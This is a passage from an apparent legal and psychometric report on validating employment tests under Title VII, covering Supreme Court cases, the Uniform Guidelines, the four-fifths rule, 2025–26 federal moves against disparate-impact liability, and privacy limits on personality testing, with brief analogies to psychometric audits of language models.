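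The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed and identified four main defects. First, the results did not cover the jobs for which the company used the tests. Neither form of the Wonderlic correlated significantly with the rankings in two job groups, and only one form did in four others, although the two forms were supposed to be interchangeable. Under the EEOC's guidelines of the time, an employer could extend a test from a studied job to an unstudied one only if the jobs did not differ significantly. Albemarle could not show this because nobody had analysed what the jobs involved. The psychologist had grouped them by their position in the line of promotion.

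To validate its tests soundly, Albemarle would have had to begin with a job analysis, which systematically describes the tasks in each job and the skills they require. It could then have combined jobs with the same main tasks into larger groups. Its groups averaged about ten people, and in a group of ten a correlation must exceed about .63 to be statistically significant. Even if a test's true correlation with performance were .60 in every group, slightly fewer than half the groups would reach that level. The Court took the uneven results as a sign of real differences between the jobs, but small samples could easily have produced them. The Court's conclusion holds either way, because a study too small to distinguish these explanations cannot support using a test across the whole mill. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of .30, the company would have needed about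 85 people in similar jobs.

The second defect was the criterion. Supervisors had to compare workers in different jobs and decide which one "did a better job than the person they were rating against". One supervisor might have rewarded speed and another reliability or a pleasant manner, and nobody could find out afterwards which standard each had used. Supervisors' ratings were acceptable in principle, but a sound study would have used a form that listed the important duties of each job and described good and poor performance of each duty. It could also have checked how far the two supervisors agreed and compared their ratings with records of errors or output.

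Third, most of the jobs in the study were near the top of their lines of promotion, but the company used the tests to screen people for entry. A test that identifies the best senior operators may reveal little about the minimum a newcomer needs. The Court allowed employers to test for a higher job if the great majority of new employees will probably reach it within a reasonable time. Albemarle could have produced promotion records to show this, or studied entry-level workers instead.

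Fourth, the workers in the study were experienced and almost all white, while the applicants who had to take the tests were younger, mostly inexperienced and in many cases not white. Experience can raise both test scores and performance ratings, so a correlation among experienced workers may not hold among beginners. A predictive study of real applicants would have been the best remedy. The EEOC's guidelines also called for separate results for minority and nonminority workers where feasible. The Court accepted that past discrimination had probably made this impossible for the upper jobs, but Albemarle had not shown that it was impossible for the lower ones.

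In two footnotes, the Court considered how far to trust Albemarle's validation studies. Albemarle said it had validated the Beta locally years before, but it had kept no record, and plant officials remembered only the outlines. The Court refused to accept this "vague and unsubstantiated hearsay" as proof. It also noted that the company's own officials had run the new study just before trial without a neutral observer, and said courts must examine such studies "with great care". An AI developer that validates its own audit test shortly before a product launch would invite similar caution.

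The Court measured the study against the EEOC's guidelines, which it said deserved "great deference" although the agency had not issued them as formal regulations. Chief Justice Burger and Justice Blackmun thought this gave the guidelines too much weight. Blackmun warned that if validation became impossibly expensive, employers would protect themselves by hiring by informal quotas. The cost was a real problem, particularly for small firms. But Albemarle could have fixed much of what it got wrong cheaply, since a clearer rating form and a description of the jobs cost far less than a long follow-up study.

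### Training success as the criterion

A year later the Court was much more lenient. Applicants to the police force in Washington, D.C. had to score at least 40 out of 80 on Test 21, a vocabulary and reading test that the federal Civil Service Commission had developed. Black applicants failed it about four times as often as white applicants. Rejected applicants sued, and their case reached the Supreme Court as *Washington v. Davis* (1976).

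The case is best known for holding that unequal results do not by themselves prove unconstitutional discrimination, but the Court also ruled on job-relatedness. Title VII did not formally govern the lawsuit, but the parties had argued it under similar standards, which the Court applied. The city relied on a study correlating Test 21 scores with recruits' average marks on the final exams of a 17-week training course. The majority held that a positive relationship with performance in training was enough, whether or not the test predicted performance as a police officer.

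The majority argued on practical grounds that recruits have to learn the law and procedures before they can do the job, and that someone who reads poorly will probably struggle in training. It also argued that a police department learns the results of training within months, while good measures of police work are slow and difficult to obtain.

Justice Brennan, joined by Justice Marshall, dissented. He accepted that training might serve as a criterion if the course taught what officers needed and the marks showed how well recruits had learned it. He found no proof of either. The examinations were not in the record. The study treated an average of 85 as good without showing what that mark meant, and every recruit eventually passed because those who struggled received help until they did. In the same study, Test 21 scores and training marks each predicted job performance for white officers but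 not for Black officers.

Brennan had the stronger argument about the evidence. Test 21 and the final examinations both depended on reading and written answers, so they could have correlated well even if neither had much to do with police work. Even the Civil Service Commission, which had developed the test, told the Court that the record did not show whether the examination marks properly measured training or whether the training was relevant to the job. A psychometric AI audit can have the same weakness if its designers validate one questionnaire against another and never observe how the model behaves in use.

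The precedent is also narrower than it may seem. Justice Stevens, who joined the majority, wrote that the trial court did not have to apply Title VII standards as strictly as it would in a case brought under Title VII.

### The validation rules of the Uniform Guidelines

The dispute over Test 21 exposed a conflict between federal agencies. The Civil Service Commission's instructions listed success in training as an acceptable objective for a test, but the EEOC's rules did not expressly allow it. The notice adopting the EEOC's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* acknowledged that two sets of guidelines existed, and the *Uniform Guidelines* replaced both.

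Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an employer must validate a selection procedure only if the procedure has an adverse impact, meaning that it selects one group at a substantially lower rate than another. The employer may then use any of three kinds of study, which correspond to the professional categories of criterion, content and construct evidence.

| Kind of study | What the employer has to show | Use with a personality inventory |
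|---|---|---|
| Criterion-related | Scores predict or correlate significantly with important parts of job performance | Acceptable |
| Content | The test is a representative sample of important parts of the job | Not acceptable as the only or main support |
| Construct | The test measures a characteristic, and that characteristic matters for important work behaviour | Acceptable, but needs criterion evidence from the job or a closely similar one |

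Each of these studies must start from information about the job, usually a full job analysis. An employer may skip the full analysis for a few concrete criteria, including error rates, absenteeism and length of service, if it can show that they matter in its workplace. The other technical rules address most of what went wrong at Albemarle. Under them, employers should develop rating instructions carefully, keep test scores from the people who rate performance, and study a sample that resembles the available applicants as closely as feasible.

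The Guidelines also settled part of the argument in Washington v. Davis. An employer may use training as a criterion, but it has to measure success properly and show that the training is relevant to the job. It can show this by comparing the course content with the work, or by showing that people who do better in training later do better on the job. Where the criterion is a written test, the agencies said they would review its relevance closely. These conditions are close to the ones Brennan wanted.

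A correlation normally counts if chance would produce one as large no more than one time in twenty. The agencies set no minimum size, because a weak predictor may be acceptable in one setting and not in another. But they planned to look closely at a low correlation from a large study if the test had a large adverse impact. This was sensible, because with enough people almost any correlation becomes statistically significant, including one too small to justify excluding anybody. They also warned employers against trying many tests or criteria and relying on the few that happened to correlate. An employer can guard against this by checking the result on a second group of people, which statisticians call cross-validation.

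#### Borrowed studies

An employer may rely on a criterion study from another company or a test publisher only if the study meets the technical standards and clearly shows validity. Job analyses must also show that employees at both workplaces perform substantially the same major work behaviours. The study should have examined fairness for the main groups in the employer's labour market, although an employer that cannot do its own fairness study may use the outside study until it can. The employer cannot rely on the study if anything else about it is likely to have affected validity significantly.

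These conditions are stricter than current professional practice. SIOP's guidance allows an employer to rely on a meta-analysis of many workplaces. The 1978 text has no separate provision for that, though it leaves room for new methods as psychologists come to accept them. The job-similarity rule makes most sense when employers borrow a single study, since a result from one unusual workplace could mislead them all, and less sense when dozens of studies agree.

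#### Records and reputation

The documentation rules let an outsider check the employer's claim. For a criterion study, the report must include:

- when and where the employer carried out the job analysis, the testing and the measurement of performance
- a full description of the criteria, with any rating forms and the instructions to raters
- the composition of the sample by race, sex and ethnic group
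- averages and spreads for all scores, and every relationship between test and criterion that the employer investigated
- uncorrected correlations alongside any corrected ones
- the alternative procedures that the employer considered, and the reasons for using a cut-off or a ranking.

The duty to report every relationship matters because a reader who sees only the significant result cannot tell how many others were tested. A company that correlates five traits with four performance measures tests 20 correlations, and on average one will look significant at the 5% level even if none is real. This average holds whether or not the measures are related to each other. An employer that reports only a corrected figure also conceals how much of it comes from the correction. Employers with 100 or fewer workers have simpler record-keeping duties.

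Under Section 9 of the Guidelines, the agencies will not accept the general reputation of a test, its author or its publisher in place of evidence of validity. They also rule out the test's name, promotional literature, figures on how many companies use it, testimonials, and the credentials of sellers or consultants. They welcome professional supervision, but not as a substitute for documented evidence. An employer remains responsible when it buys a test, so it should find out before the purchase whether the publisher will share its validity data.

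This list goes well beyond what the Court decided in Griggs. A test can be popular because it is cheap, pleasant to take or well marketed, and each new customer makes it seem more authoritative without providing evidence that it is valid. An auditor who justified a language model's trait scores on the grounds that the Big Five is popular among psychologists would also be treating popularity as evidence of validity.

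The rules let an employer keep using a test that lacks full support if it already has substantial evidence and is running a study to supply the rest. An employer that cannot run a study should change the procedure to remove the adverse impact or find another lawful justification for using the procedure.

### The burden of proof since 1991

Under Albemarle, the worker first had to prove a disparity, the employer then had to prove job-relatedness, and the worker could respond with a less harmful alternative. In Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio (1989), the Supreme Court moved the burden of proof on job-relatedness to the worker and relaxed the standard for the employer's defence. Congress put the burden back on the employer in the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

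Suppose a delivery company rejects every applicant who scores below 35 on a conscientiousness inventory, and a rejected applicant sues. The 1991 Act sets out how the case proceeds.

1. The applicant has to prove that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. She needs to show that the cut-off rejects members of her group disproportionately, because it is not enough that the company employs few of them. If the company combines its hiring steps in a way that makes them impossible to separate, she may challenge the whole process as one practice.
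2. The company then has to prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". A study that links scores to lost parcels among similar drivers would help. The company can avoid this step if it proves that the cut-off did not cause the disparity.
3. If the company succeeds, the applicant can still win by proving that it refused to adopt an alternative that would serve its needs with less disparate impact. She might propose a lower cut-off or a structured interview.

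To "prove" a point here means to persuade the court that it is more likely true than not. Producing some evidence is not enough. This matters most at the second step, where the employer loses if the evidence for and against the test's validity is evenly balanced.

Congress referred to the concepts of job-relatedness and business necessity in Griggs and the Supreme Court's other decisions before Wards Cove instead of defining the terms itself, so Albemarle and Washington v. Davis still help determine what an employer has to prove. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion would make the employer's burden much easier to meet by treating aptitude tests as presumptively job-related, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, but the opinion does not bind the courts.

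### Personality tests under the same rules

Unlike the tests in these cases, a personality inventory has no right or wrong answers, and it is doubtful that one counts as an "ability test" under the clause Congress wrote in 1964. An employer that uses one may therefore lack even the limited protection that Griggs left in place. But the duty to prove job-relatedness does not depend on the type of test. Griggs applied it to a high school diploma requirement, the 1991 Act covers any "particular employment practice", and the Guidelines mention personality.

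Content validity is the easiest way to validate a test, but under the Guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations, it is not an appropriate strategy for traits such as intelligence, personality or leadership. An employer therefore needs data showing that applicants who agree with items such as "Am always prepared" go on to perform better. Construct validation does not remove this need, because the Guidelines require criterion studies as part of it.

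The data needed to validate a personality test are hard to collect because the test's correlation with job performance is usually small. Loy and colleagues put the average validity of personality tests in high-stakes settings at .13. An observed correlation of that size is statistically significant only in a sample of about 230 people or more. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of .13, an employer would need about 460 people with both test scores and performance ratings in the same or similar jobs, and few companies have that many.

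Most employers would therefore have to rely on validity evidence from other settings. The conditions for doing so are harder to meet for personality tests than for reasoning tests, because the validity of personality tests varies more between settings. Results are more consistent for scales with questions specifically about behaviour at work, so these scales are safer for an employer that expects to defend its test.

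A significant correlation would not settle the case either. An employer that used a weak predictor to exclude many members of one group would face close review under the Guidelines, and the rejected applicants could propose a better method at the third step. But the employer does not have to prove that the test is job-related until someone has shown a disparity between groups. If a personality test rejects men and women of every race at similar rates, Title VII does not require the employer to validate it, even if the scores are unrelated to performance.

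## Adverse impact as the trigger for validation

An employer has to defend a hiring test only after someone shows that it has an adverse impact, so how large a gap between groups counts as substantial determines which tests employers have to validate. Agencies and courts usually measure the gap by comparing the groups' selection rates, which are the share of test-takers in each group who pass.

### The four-fifths rule

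Under the Uniform Guidelines, federal agencies compare each group's selection rate with the highest rate of any group. They generally regard a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose 200 men and 150 women take a test, and 120 men and 63 women pass. The rates are 60 and 42 percent, which gives a ratio of 0.70, so the employer would probably have to justify the test.

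The agencies treat four-fifths as a rule of thumb because the ratio does not account for the number of test takers. If men and women each have a 50 percent chance of passing and 50 of each apply, the ratio will fall below 0.80 by chance about a quarter of the time. The Guidelines therefore allow agencies to disregard a low ratio that is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. They also allow a ratio above 0.80 to count as adverse impact if the difference is both statistically and practically significant.

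The ratio also depends on whether one counts passes or failures. If 99 percent of one group and 97 percent of another pass, the ratio of pass rates is 0.98, but members of the second group fail three times as often. Courts do not have to follow the rule of thumb, and many give more weight to statistical significance. In Jones v. City of Boston (2014), a federal appeals court found that a hair test for drugs had a disparate impact on Black police officers, although nearly all officers of both races passed it.

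### Intent and test bias

Adverse impact differs from intentional discrimination, which lawyers call disparate treatment. An employer who picks a test to keep women out discriminates intentionally, even if the test turns out to reject few women. The adverse-impact rules, which go back to Griggs, cover employers who had no such aim.

Adverse impact also differs from test bias. Psychologists usually call a test biased if the same score predicts different performance in different groups. To check, they plot performance against scores for each group and compare the best-fitting lines.

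A test can have adverse impact without being biased, or be biased without having adverse impact. A lifting test for firefighters will pass far more men than women, but it is not biased if men and women with the same score are equally good at carrying hoses and people. Now suppose men and women pass a sales test at the same rate, but women sell more than men with the same score. That test underrates women, but because it has no adverse impact, the four-fifths rule would give nobody a reason to look for the bias.

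### Connecticut v. Teal and the bottom line

Many employers use a test as only one step in hiring, and later steps can offset a disparity at an earlier one. The U.S. Supreme Court considered such a case in Connecticut v. Teal (1982). Connecticut employees had to pass a written exam to be permanently promoted to welfare supervisor. Of 48 Black candidates, 26 passed (54 percent), compared with 206 of 259 white candidates (80 percent), so the Black pass rate was 0.68 times the white pass rate. Four Black employees sued after failing the exam. They had been doing the supervisor's job provisionally for almost two years.

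About a month before the trial, the state made its promotions from the list of people who had passed. It promoted 11 Black candidates (23 percent of those who had taken the examination) and 35 white candidates (13.5 percent). The state argued that this "bottom line", which favoured Black candidates, was a complete defence.

The Court rejected the defence by five votes to four. Justice Brennan wrote for the majority that Title VII protects individuals, so an employer cannot make up for unfairly excluding one Black candidate by promoting another. Justice Powell, dissenting, pointed out that the plaintiffs relied on group statistics to prove their case while denying the state the right to use them in its defence. He also feared that employers would drop tests or turn to quotas to avoid the cost of validation.

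Although Powell had identified a real oddity, the majority's rule makes more sense as a way of checking tests, because the state's later promotions could not show whether the examination measured anything a supervisor needs. Under that rule, a rejected applicant can challenge a personality inventory used as a separate hurdle even if the company's final hires are balanced. The Guidelines are more lenient than Teal, since the agencies say they will not usually take action over one step if the whole process has no adverse impact. That policy limits only the agencies, so a private plaintiff can still rely on Teal.

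### The ban on adjusting scores by group

An employer may not remove a disparity by scoring each group against its own average. The US Employment Service did something similar with its aptitude battery in the 1980s, reporting each applicant's percentile within the applicant's own racial or ethnic group. Congress banned the practice in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which prohibits adjusting scores, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

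The ban affects personality tests because psychologists often interpret them with separate norms for men and women, as IPIP suggests. Suppose men average 35 on an agreeableness scale and women 38, both with an SD of 6. A man who scores 40 is 0.83 SD above the male average and is rated high, while a woman with the same score is 0.33 SD above the female average and is rated average. A counsellor may find this comparison useful, but an employer who hired on the converted scores would be treating identical answers differently because of sex. For this reason, psychologists developed combined norms for the MMPI that employers could use in screening.

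Employers can still lawfully reduce a disparity by lowering the cut-off for everyone, giving the test less weight, or replacing it. Connecticut had set its cut-off at 65 for all candidates, apparently to reduce the effect of lower average scores among Black candidates.

### Why personality tests seldom set off the trigger

Whether the ratio of two groups' pass rates falls below four-fifths depends on the gap between their average scores and on how strict the cut-off is. Assume scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same SD, and half of the higher-scoring group passes. If the other group's average is 0.1 SD lower, 46 percent of its members pass, and the ratio is 0.92. If its average is a full SD lower, 16 percent pass, and the ratio is 0.32. The table gives the ratio for other cut-offs.

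| Gap between group averages | 90% of higher-scoring group pass | 50% pass | 10% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 SD | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 0.25 SD | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 SD | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| 1 SD | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.11 |

If 90 percent of the higher-scoring group pass, the gap between the groups' mean scores has to reach about 0.70 SD before the ratio of their pass rates drops below four-fifths. If 50 percent pass, a gap of 0.25 SD is enough, and if 10 percent pass, 0.12 SD is enough. An employer that uses an inventory to reject a few very low scorers is therefore much less likely to trigger the validation requirement than one that hires only the top scorers.

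Gaps between racial groups on broad personality traits are mostly small. Foldes, Duehr and Ones (2008), in *Group Differences in Personality*, pooled American studies and found differences between Black and white respondents of less than 0.2 SD on each of the Big Five, with wider gaps on some narrower scales such as sociability. Roth, Bevier and colleagues (2001), in *Ethnic Group Differences in Cognitive Ability in Employment and Educational Settings*, found an average gap of about 1 SD on tests of general reasoning, though it was smaller among applicants for the same job. This contrast helps explain why the leading cases on validation concerned tests of reasoning and knowledge, although the averages do not show why the groups differ.

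Differences between men and women are the main exception. *Gender Differences in Personality across the Ten Aspects of the Big Five* (Weisberg, DeYoung and Hirsh, 2011) found that women averaged about 0.48 SD higher than men on agreeableness and 0.39 SD higher on neuroticism. If half of women passed an agreeableness cut-off, about 32 percent of men would pass, a ratio of 0.63. If half of men passed a cut-off for emotional stability (low neuroticism), about 35 percent of women would pass, a ratio of 0.70. Title VII protects both sexes, so either cut-off could lead to a claim.

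But these two gaps run in opposite directions, so combining the scales into one score largely cancels them. Suppose a vendor adds standardised scores for agreeableness, emotional stability and conscientiousness, men and women are equally conscientious, and each pair of scales correlates .30. Women lead by 0.48 on the first scale and trail by 0.39 on the second, so they lead by 0.09 on the sum. The SD of the sum is √(3 + 6 × .30), or 2.19, so the gap is about 0.04 SD. At almost any cut-off, men and women would pass at nearly the same rate. Teal would not help a rejected applicant much, because the employer never required a passing score on any separate scale.

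#### The Target settlement

Employment assessments with a psychological component sometimes have an adverse impact. In August 2015 the EEOC announced that the retailer Target would pay $2.8 million to resolve the agency's findings about three assessments the company had formerly used for professional jobs. The EEOC had found reasonable cause to believe the assessments disproportionately screened out Black, Asian and female applicants and were not sufficiently job-related. The payment covered thousands of unsuccessful applicants. Target denied wrongdoing, but it had stopped using the assessments and agreed to validate and monitor any new ones.

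The EEOC did not publish the pass rates or the tests' names, so we cannot tell from the settlement how large the gaps were or whether a standard personality scale produced them. The case also never reached a judge. The agency did find that Target had failed to keep enough data to assess the effect of its hiring procedures, which shows how much such assessments depend on employers' records.

#### Weak tests that nobody has to validate

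Group differences in selection rates trigger the validation requirement, but they have little to do with whether a test works. An employer that hired by coin toss would select every group at about the same rate, so the adverse-impact rules would not require it to validate its method. But an employer with an accurate reasoning test might have to defend it in court because the scores differ by race. A personality inventory with a validity of .13, the average that Loy and colleagues found in high-stakes settings, is closer to the coin toss in both accuracy and group differences. Because those differences are often small, a company can reject thousands of applicants with the inventory and never need a validation study.

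Using adverse impact as the trigger for validation makes sense for a discrimination law, which Congress wrote to remove unjustified barriers between groups rather than to ensure that employers choose well. But it means that a lack of lawsuits over a personality test is not evidence that the test is valid, and a vendor who advertises "no adverse impact" has not shown that the test predicts job performance.

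Adverse impact could not trigger a duty to validate scores in a psychometric AI audit, because the language model is the only test taker and there are no groups of applicants whose selection rates could differ. The duty would have to depend on something else, such as how the auditor proposes to use the scores.

### The federal case against adverse-impact liability

Even this limited trigger has lost most of its federal support. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to give low priority to enforcing it. The order states that such liability creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ between groups. That September, according to the Associated Press, the EEOC told its staff to close pending worker complaints based on disparate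 impact.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, made the legal argument on June 9, 2026, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The argument starts from the principle that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal results. Nearly every job requirement affects some groups more than others. The office argues that employers who risk liability whenever results differ will protect themselves by making decisions based on race, and that the government may not push private companies into discrimination it could not order directly.

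Its main example is Ricci v. DeStefano (2009). New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better and the city feared a disparate-impact suit if it used them. The Supreme Court ruled that the city had discriminated against those who would have been promoted. In a separate opinion, Justice Scalia warned that the Court would eventually have to decide whether disparate-impact liability was constitutional. He suggested that it might survive as a tool to "smoke out" hidden intent to discriminate.

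The Office of Legal Counsel adopts that suggestion and proposes a narrower reading of each step in a lawsuit:

- The applicant must show that the particular practice caused the disparity, both when filing the claim and later in the case.
- The employer needs to show only that the practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose.
- The applicant must then prove that an available alternative would have less disparate impact and serve the employer equally well, taking cost into account.

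The second change matters most for validation. Selection procedures would be presumed job-related, and only those with "no plausible job-relatedness" could lead to liability. The office's examples include aptitude tests, SAT scores and high-school graduation requirements. It does not mention personality inventories, but an employer could easily argue, without showing any correlation, that a questionnaire about being organised and dependable is plausibly related to most jobs.

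On this reading, the Guidelines demand far too much. The office counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for a criterion study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study, in addition to the technical standards for the research itself. It argues that a typical employer cannot understand these demands, and that they lead to expensive studies, followed by more expensive litigation over whether the studies were good enough. They also discourage employers from trying new methods.

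The Guidelines exempt employers whose procedures have no adverse impact, but the office gives this exemption little weight because an employer often cannot know whether it qualifies until it has analysed its results by race and sex, and because virtually every practice has some adverse impact on some group. The second point is true of small differences but much less true of differences large enough to break the four-fifths rule, as the figures for personality scales show. However, an employer that compares many small groups will find some low ratios by chance.

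### The critics' replies

On July 1, 2026, a group of former EEOC officials, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal, which the law firm Husch Blackwell summarizes in *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). The officials point out that since 1964 Title VII has banned both intentional discrimination and practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They say that a presumption of job-relatedness contradicts the statute and the Supreme Court's decisions.

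The critics' reading of the text is stronger. The 1991 Act puts the burden of proving job-relatedness on the employer, and a presumption in the employer's favour largely reverses that. The office's list also includes a high-school diploma, the kind of requirement the Court struck down in Griggs. The office explains Griggs as a case with a serious risk of intentional discrimination, given Duke Power's history. That is plausible as history, but the Court decided the case on the assumption that there was no such intent.

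The constitutional argument is harder to dismiss. The majority in Ricci left the constitutional issue open, and the Court warned in a 2015 housing case that liability based solely on a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions. The former officials object that the office relies on a concurrence by Scalia that no other justice joined, and they think it misuses Louisiana v. Callais, a 2026 Supreme Court decision on race in drawing electoral districts. They also object that the office offers no evidence that employers are being pressured into race-based decisions. In Ricci, one city did face such pressure, but a single case is not evidence of how common it is.

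Much of the pressure to hire by quota comes from the cost of validation, as Justice Blackmun warned in Albemarle, because an employer with good evidence for its test can keep the test and defend the results. That cost is a reason to simplify documentation and make wider use of borrowed evidence, but not to accept a test on plausibility alone. Any competent study already produces several of the 34 documentation items, such as averages and standard deviations. The office regards even a race-neutral change, such as Connecticut's lower pass mark, as intentional discrimination if its purpose was to alter the racial balance.

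The former officials also describe disparate-impact law as one of the few legal safeguards that make employers examine whether automated hiring tools create unjustified barriers. They argue that under the new reading, employers could adopt AI screening without checking it against the requirements of the job.

Before the opinion appeared, industrial psychologists had objected to dropping the Guidelines. SIOP (2025) said it "strongly opposes" rescission and asked the agencies to replace the Guidelines if they did rescind them. It warned that courts and states would otherwise develop inconsistent standards, which would be costly for companies operating in several states. SIOP's members do validation work for a living, so they have an interest in the outcome, but the warning about inconsistent standards doesn't depend on that interest.

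### What the agencies have changed

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) acted first. Its rule removing the Guidelines from federal hiring regulations took effect on July 31, 2026, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. But OPM kept its longstanding requirements that federal hiring practices be job-related, professionally developed and based on sound job analysis. These apply whether or not a test affects one group more than another. A federal agency that uses a conscientiousness inventory must therefore still connect it to the job, while a private employer whose pass rates are equal across groups does not have to.

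The EEOC has split its rescission into two parts. Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements* (2026) reports that the agency listed the interpretive parts of the Guidelines for final action without first issuing a proposal, and planned a separate proposal to end the record-keeping rules. The likely reason is that under Title VII the EEOC can make binding rules only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting, as it acknowledges in its regulatory plan. The validation sections state the agency's interpretation of the law, which it can withdraw more easily than a binding rule.

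Ogletree pointed out that the agency's agenda described its plans and did not change existing law. Law360 reported that the proposed rescission had reached the White House for review by October, but news outlets had reported no final rule by early December. On October 28, the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records, effective immediately. The Office of Legal Counsel had criticised the agency's advice on background checks as an example of excessive demands on employers.

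The Labor Department has also proposed to rescind its own copy of the Guidelines, which applies to federal contractors, according to Littler's *OFCCP Proposes New Rules*.

#### The loss of data on disparities

Changes to record-keeping may matter as much as changes to the validation rules, because nobody can prove a disparity without data. The Guidelines require employers to keep records showing how their selection procedures affect different groups. On June 24, 2026, the White House's regulatory office renewed its approval of those requirements without change until June 2029 (DirectEmployers, 2026). The Office of Legal Counsel had called the Guidelines unlawful two weeks earlier. Seyfarth notes that existing obligations continue until the EEOC completes its rulemaking.

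The EEOC has also proposed to stop collecting the annual reports that larger employers have filed since 1966 on the race and sex of their workforces. Olson and Savage (2026), in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*, report that the commissioners approved the proposal by two votes to one in July. The EEOC (2026) said the collection was potentially unconstitutional and not needed to enforce the law. Olson and Savage write that the agency has historically used the reports to set enforcement priorities and inform some investigations.

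Losing the annual reports would make it harder to spot companies worth investigating, but the reports cover employees and don't show who failed a test. The records kept under the Guidelines are closer to what a rejected applicant needs. Without them, an applicant might have to reconstruct pass rates by race and sex from a vendor's files, if the vendor recorded that information.

### What applicants can still enforce

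The Civil Rights Act remains in force despite these changes. The opinion binds only the EEOC, which requested it, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Zheliabovskii (2026) points out in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* that rejected applicants can still sue under Title VII. Judges still have to follow Griggs, Albemarle and Teal unless the Supreme Court overrules them. A company that stopped validating its tests because of the opinion could therefore lose a private lawsuit over them years later.

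Private suits are a weaker check than agency enforcement. An applicant usually cannot see anyone's results but her own, so she needs a lawyer willing to pay for statistical experts before knowing whether there is a disparity. Suing a vendor whose software screens applicants for many employers may be more practical, because one lawsuit can cover a very large number of decisions.

Mobley v. Workday is the best-known example. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's hiring software, and was rejected each time. He alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability, and that many of the applications required him to take a Workday-branded assessment or personality test. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday denies the claims.

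In July 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed Derek Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination against Workday but let his disparate-impact claims continue. She held that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers, because they had allegedly delegated rejecting candidates to its software. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over can join. These preliminary rulings did not decide whether the software has a disparate impact.

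The Justice Department's argument does not cover the age claim. Its Office of Legal Counsel says it leaves out age discrimination because the Constitution treats classifications by race as suspect but not classifications by age. But age claims put less pressure on employers to validate their tests. An employer can defeat one by proving that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is an easier defence than business necessity.

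Husch Blackwell notes that state and local agencies can also enforce their own statutes, some of which go further than Title VII. New Jersey has its own disparate-impact rules (see the guide by DCI Consulting, 2026), and New York City requires bias audits of some automated hiring tools. A national employer may therefore have to keep validating a test for applicants in some states after federal agencies have stopped asking for evidence of its validity.

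## Privacy, medical and polygraph limits on testing

If every group passes a test at a similar rate, the employer may never have to show that the test works. The employer can still violate privacy law, disability law or the federal ban on lie detectors, which restrict tests because of the questions they contain or the information they reveal. Under some of these rules, evidence that a test predicts job performance is no defence.

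### Questions about religion and sex

The best-known privacy case is *Soroka v. Dayton Hudson Corporation*, which the California Court of Appeal decided in 1991. Target, then part of Dayton Hudson, required applicants for store security jobs to answer 704 true-false questions that combined the MMPI with the California Psychological Inventory. Target's guards carried handcuffs and could use force on suspected shoplifters, and the company wanted to screen out emotionally unstable applicants. The questions included "I feel sure that there is only one true religion", "I believe my sins are unpardonable" and "I am very strongly attracted by members of my own sex". Sibi Soroka got the job but objected to the test, and he sued with two applicants Target had not hired, one of them a Mormon.

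California's constitution makes privacy an inalienable right, which binds private employers as well as the state. The trial judge had asked only whether the testing was reasonable, following an earlier decision that applicants deserve less protection than employees because they can decline both the test and the job. The appeal court applied a stricter standard to both groups. Target had to show a compelling interest, meaning a reason strong enough to justify intruding on a basic right, and a clear link between the questions and a guard's duties. The court accepted that Target needed stable guards, but the company had offered no evidence that religious belief or sexual orientation affected anyone's stability or ability to do the work.

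The court looked at the questions one by one, although Target saw only a consulting firm's ratings and recommendation, not the answers. A psychologist could also object that no single MMPI item has to relate to the job, because testers interpret only the scale totals. Looking at each question is still the better approach for a privacy claim, because an applicant reveals something intimate by answering, however the total is used. Employers may also lose little by dropping intrusive questions. One of Soroka's experts pointed out that a revised version of the test had dropped some of them, partly because they added little to its validity.

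Much of the evidence was about the test's accuracy. Target had never done a formal validation study. Before adopting the test, it had tried it on 17 or 18 of its more successful guards but no unsuccessful ones, so the results could not show whether the test distinguished successful guards from unsuccessful ones. Two of Target's experts had previously called the MMPI virtually useless for screening applicants. Soroka's side suggested that the test turned away 61 percent of qualified applicants. Target's experts disputed that figure and the rest of the criticism.

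Soroka had asked for a preliminary injunction, so the court decided only that he would probably win at trial. The California Supreme Court then agreed to review the decision, which under the rules of the time meant it no longer counted as precedent. The parties settled in 1993, before the court could rule. A year later, in a case about drug tests for college athletes, the California Supreme Court held that not every intrusion on privacy has to be justified by a compelling interest. Judges now weigh most intrusions against competing legitimate interests, so an employer with a validated test and fewer intimate questions would have a much better chance than Target had.

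In McKenna v. Fargo (1978), a federal court in New Jersey upheld psychological testing of applicants for firefighting jobs in Jersey City. According to FindLaw's *Personality Testing in Employment*, an article by two lawyers who defend employers, the court agreed that questions about sexual, religious and social attitudes burdened the applicants' right to privacy. But it found that the city's interest in rejecting people who could not withstand the pressures of firefighting justified the burden. The city was a public employer, so the US Constitution applied to it directly. Applicants to private companies have to rely on state law, and according to the article, ten state constitutions protect privacy.

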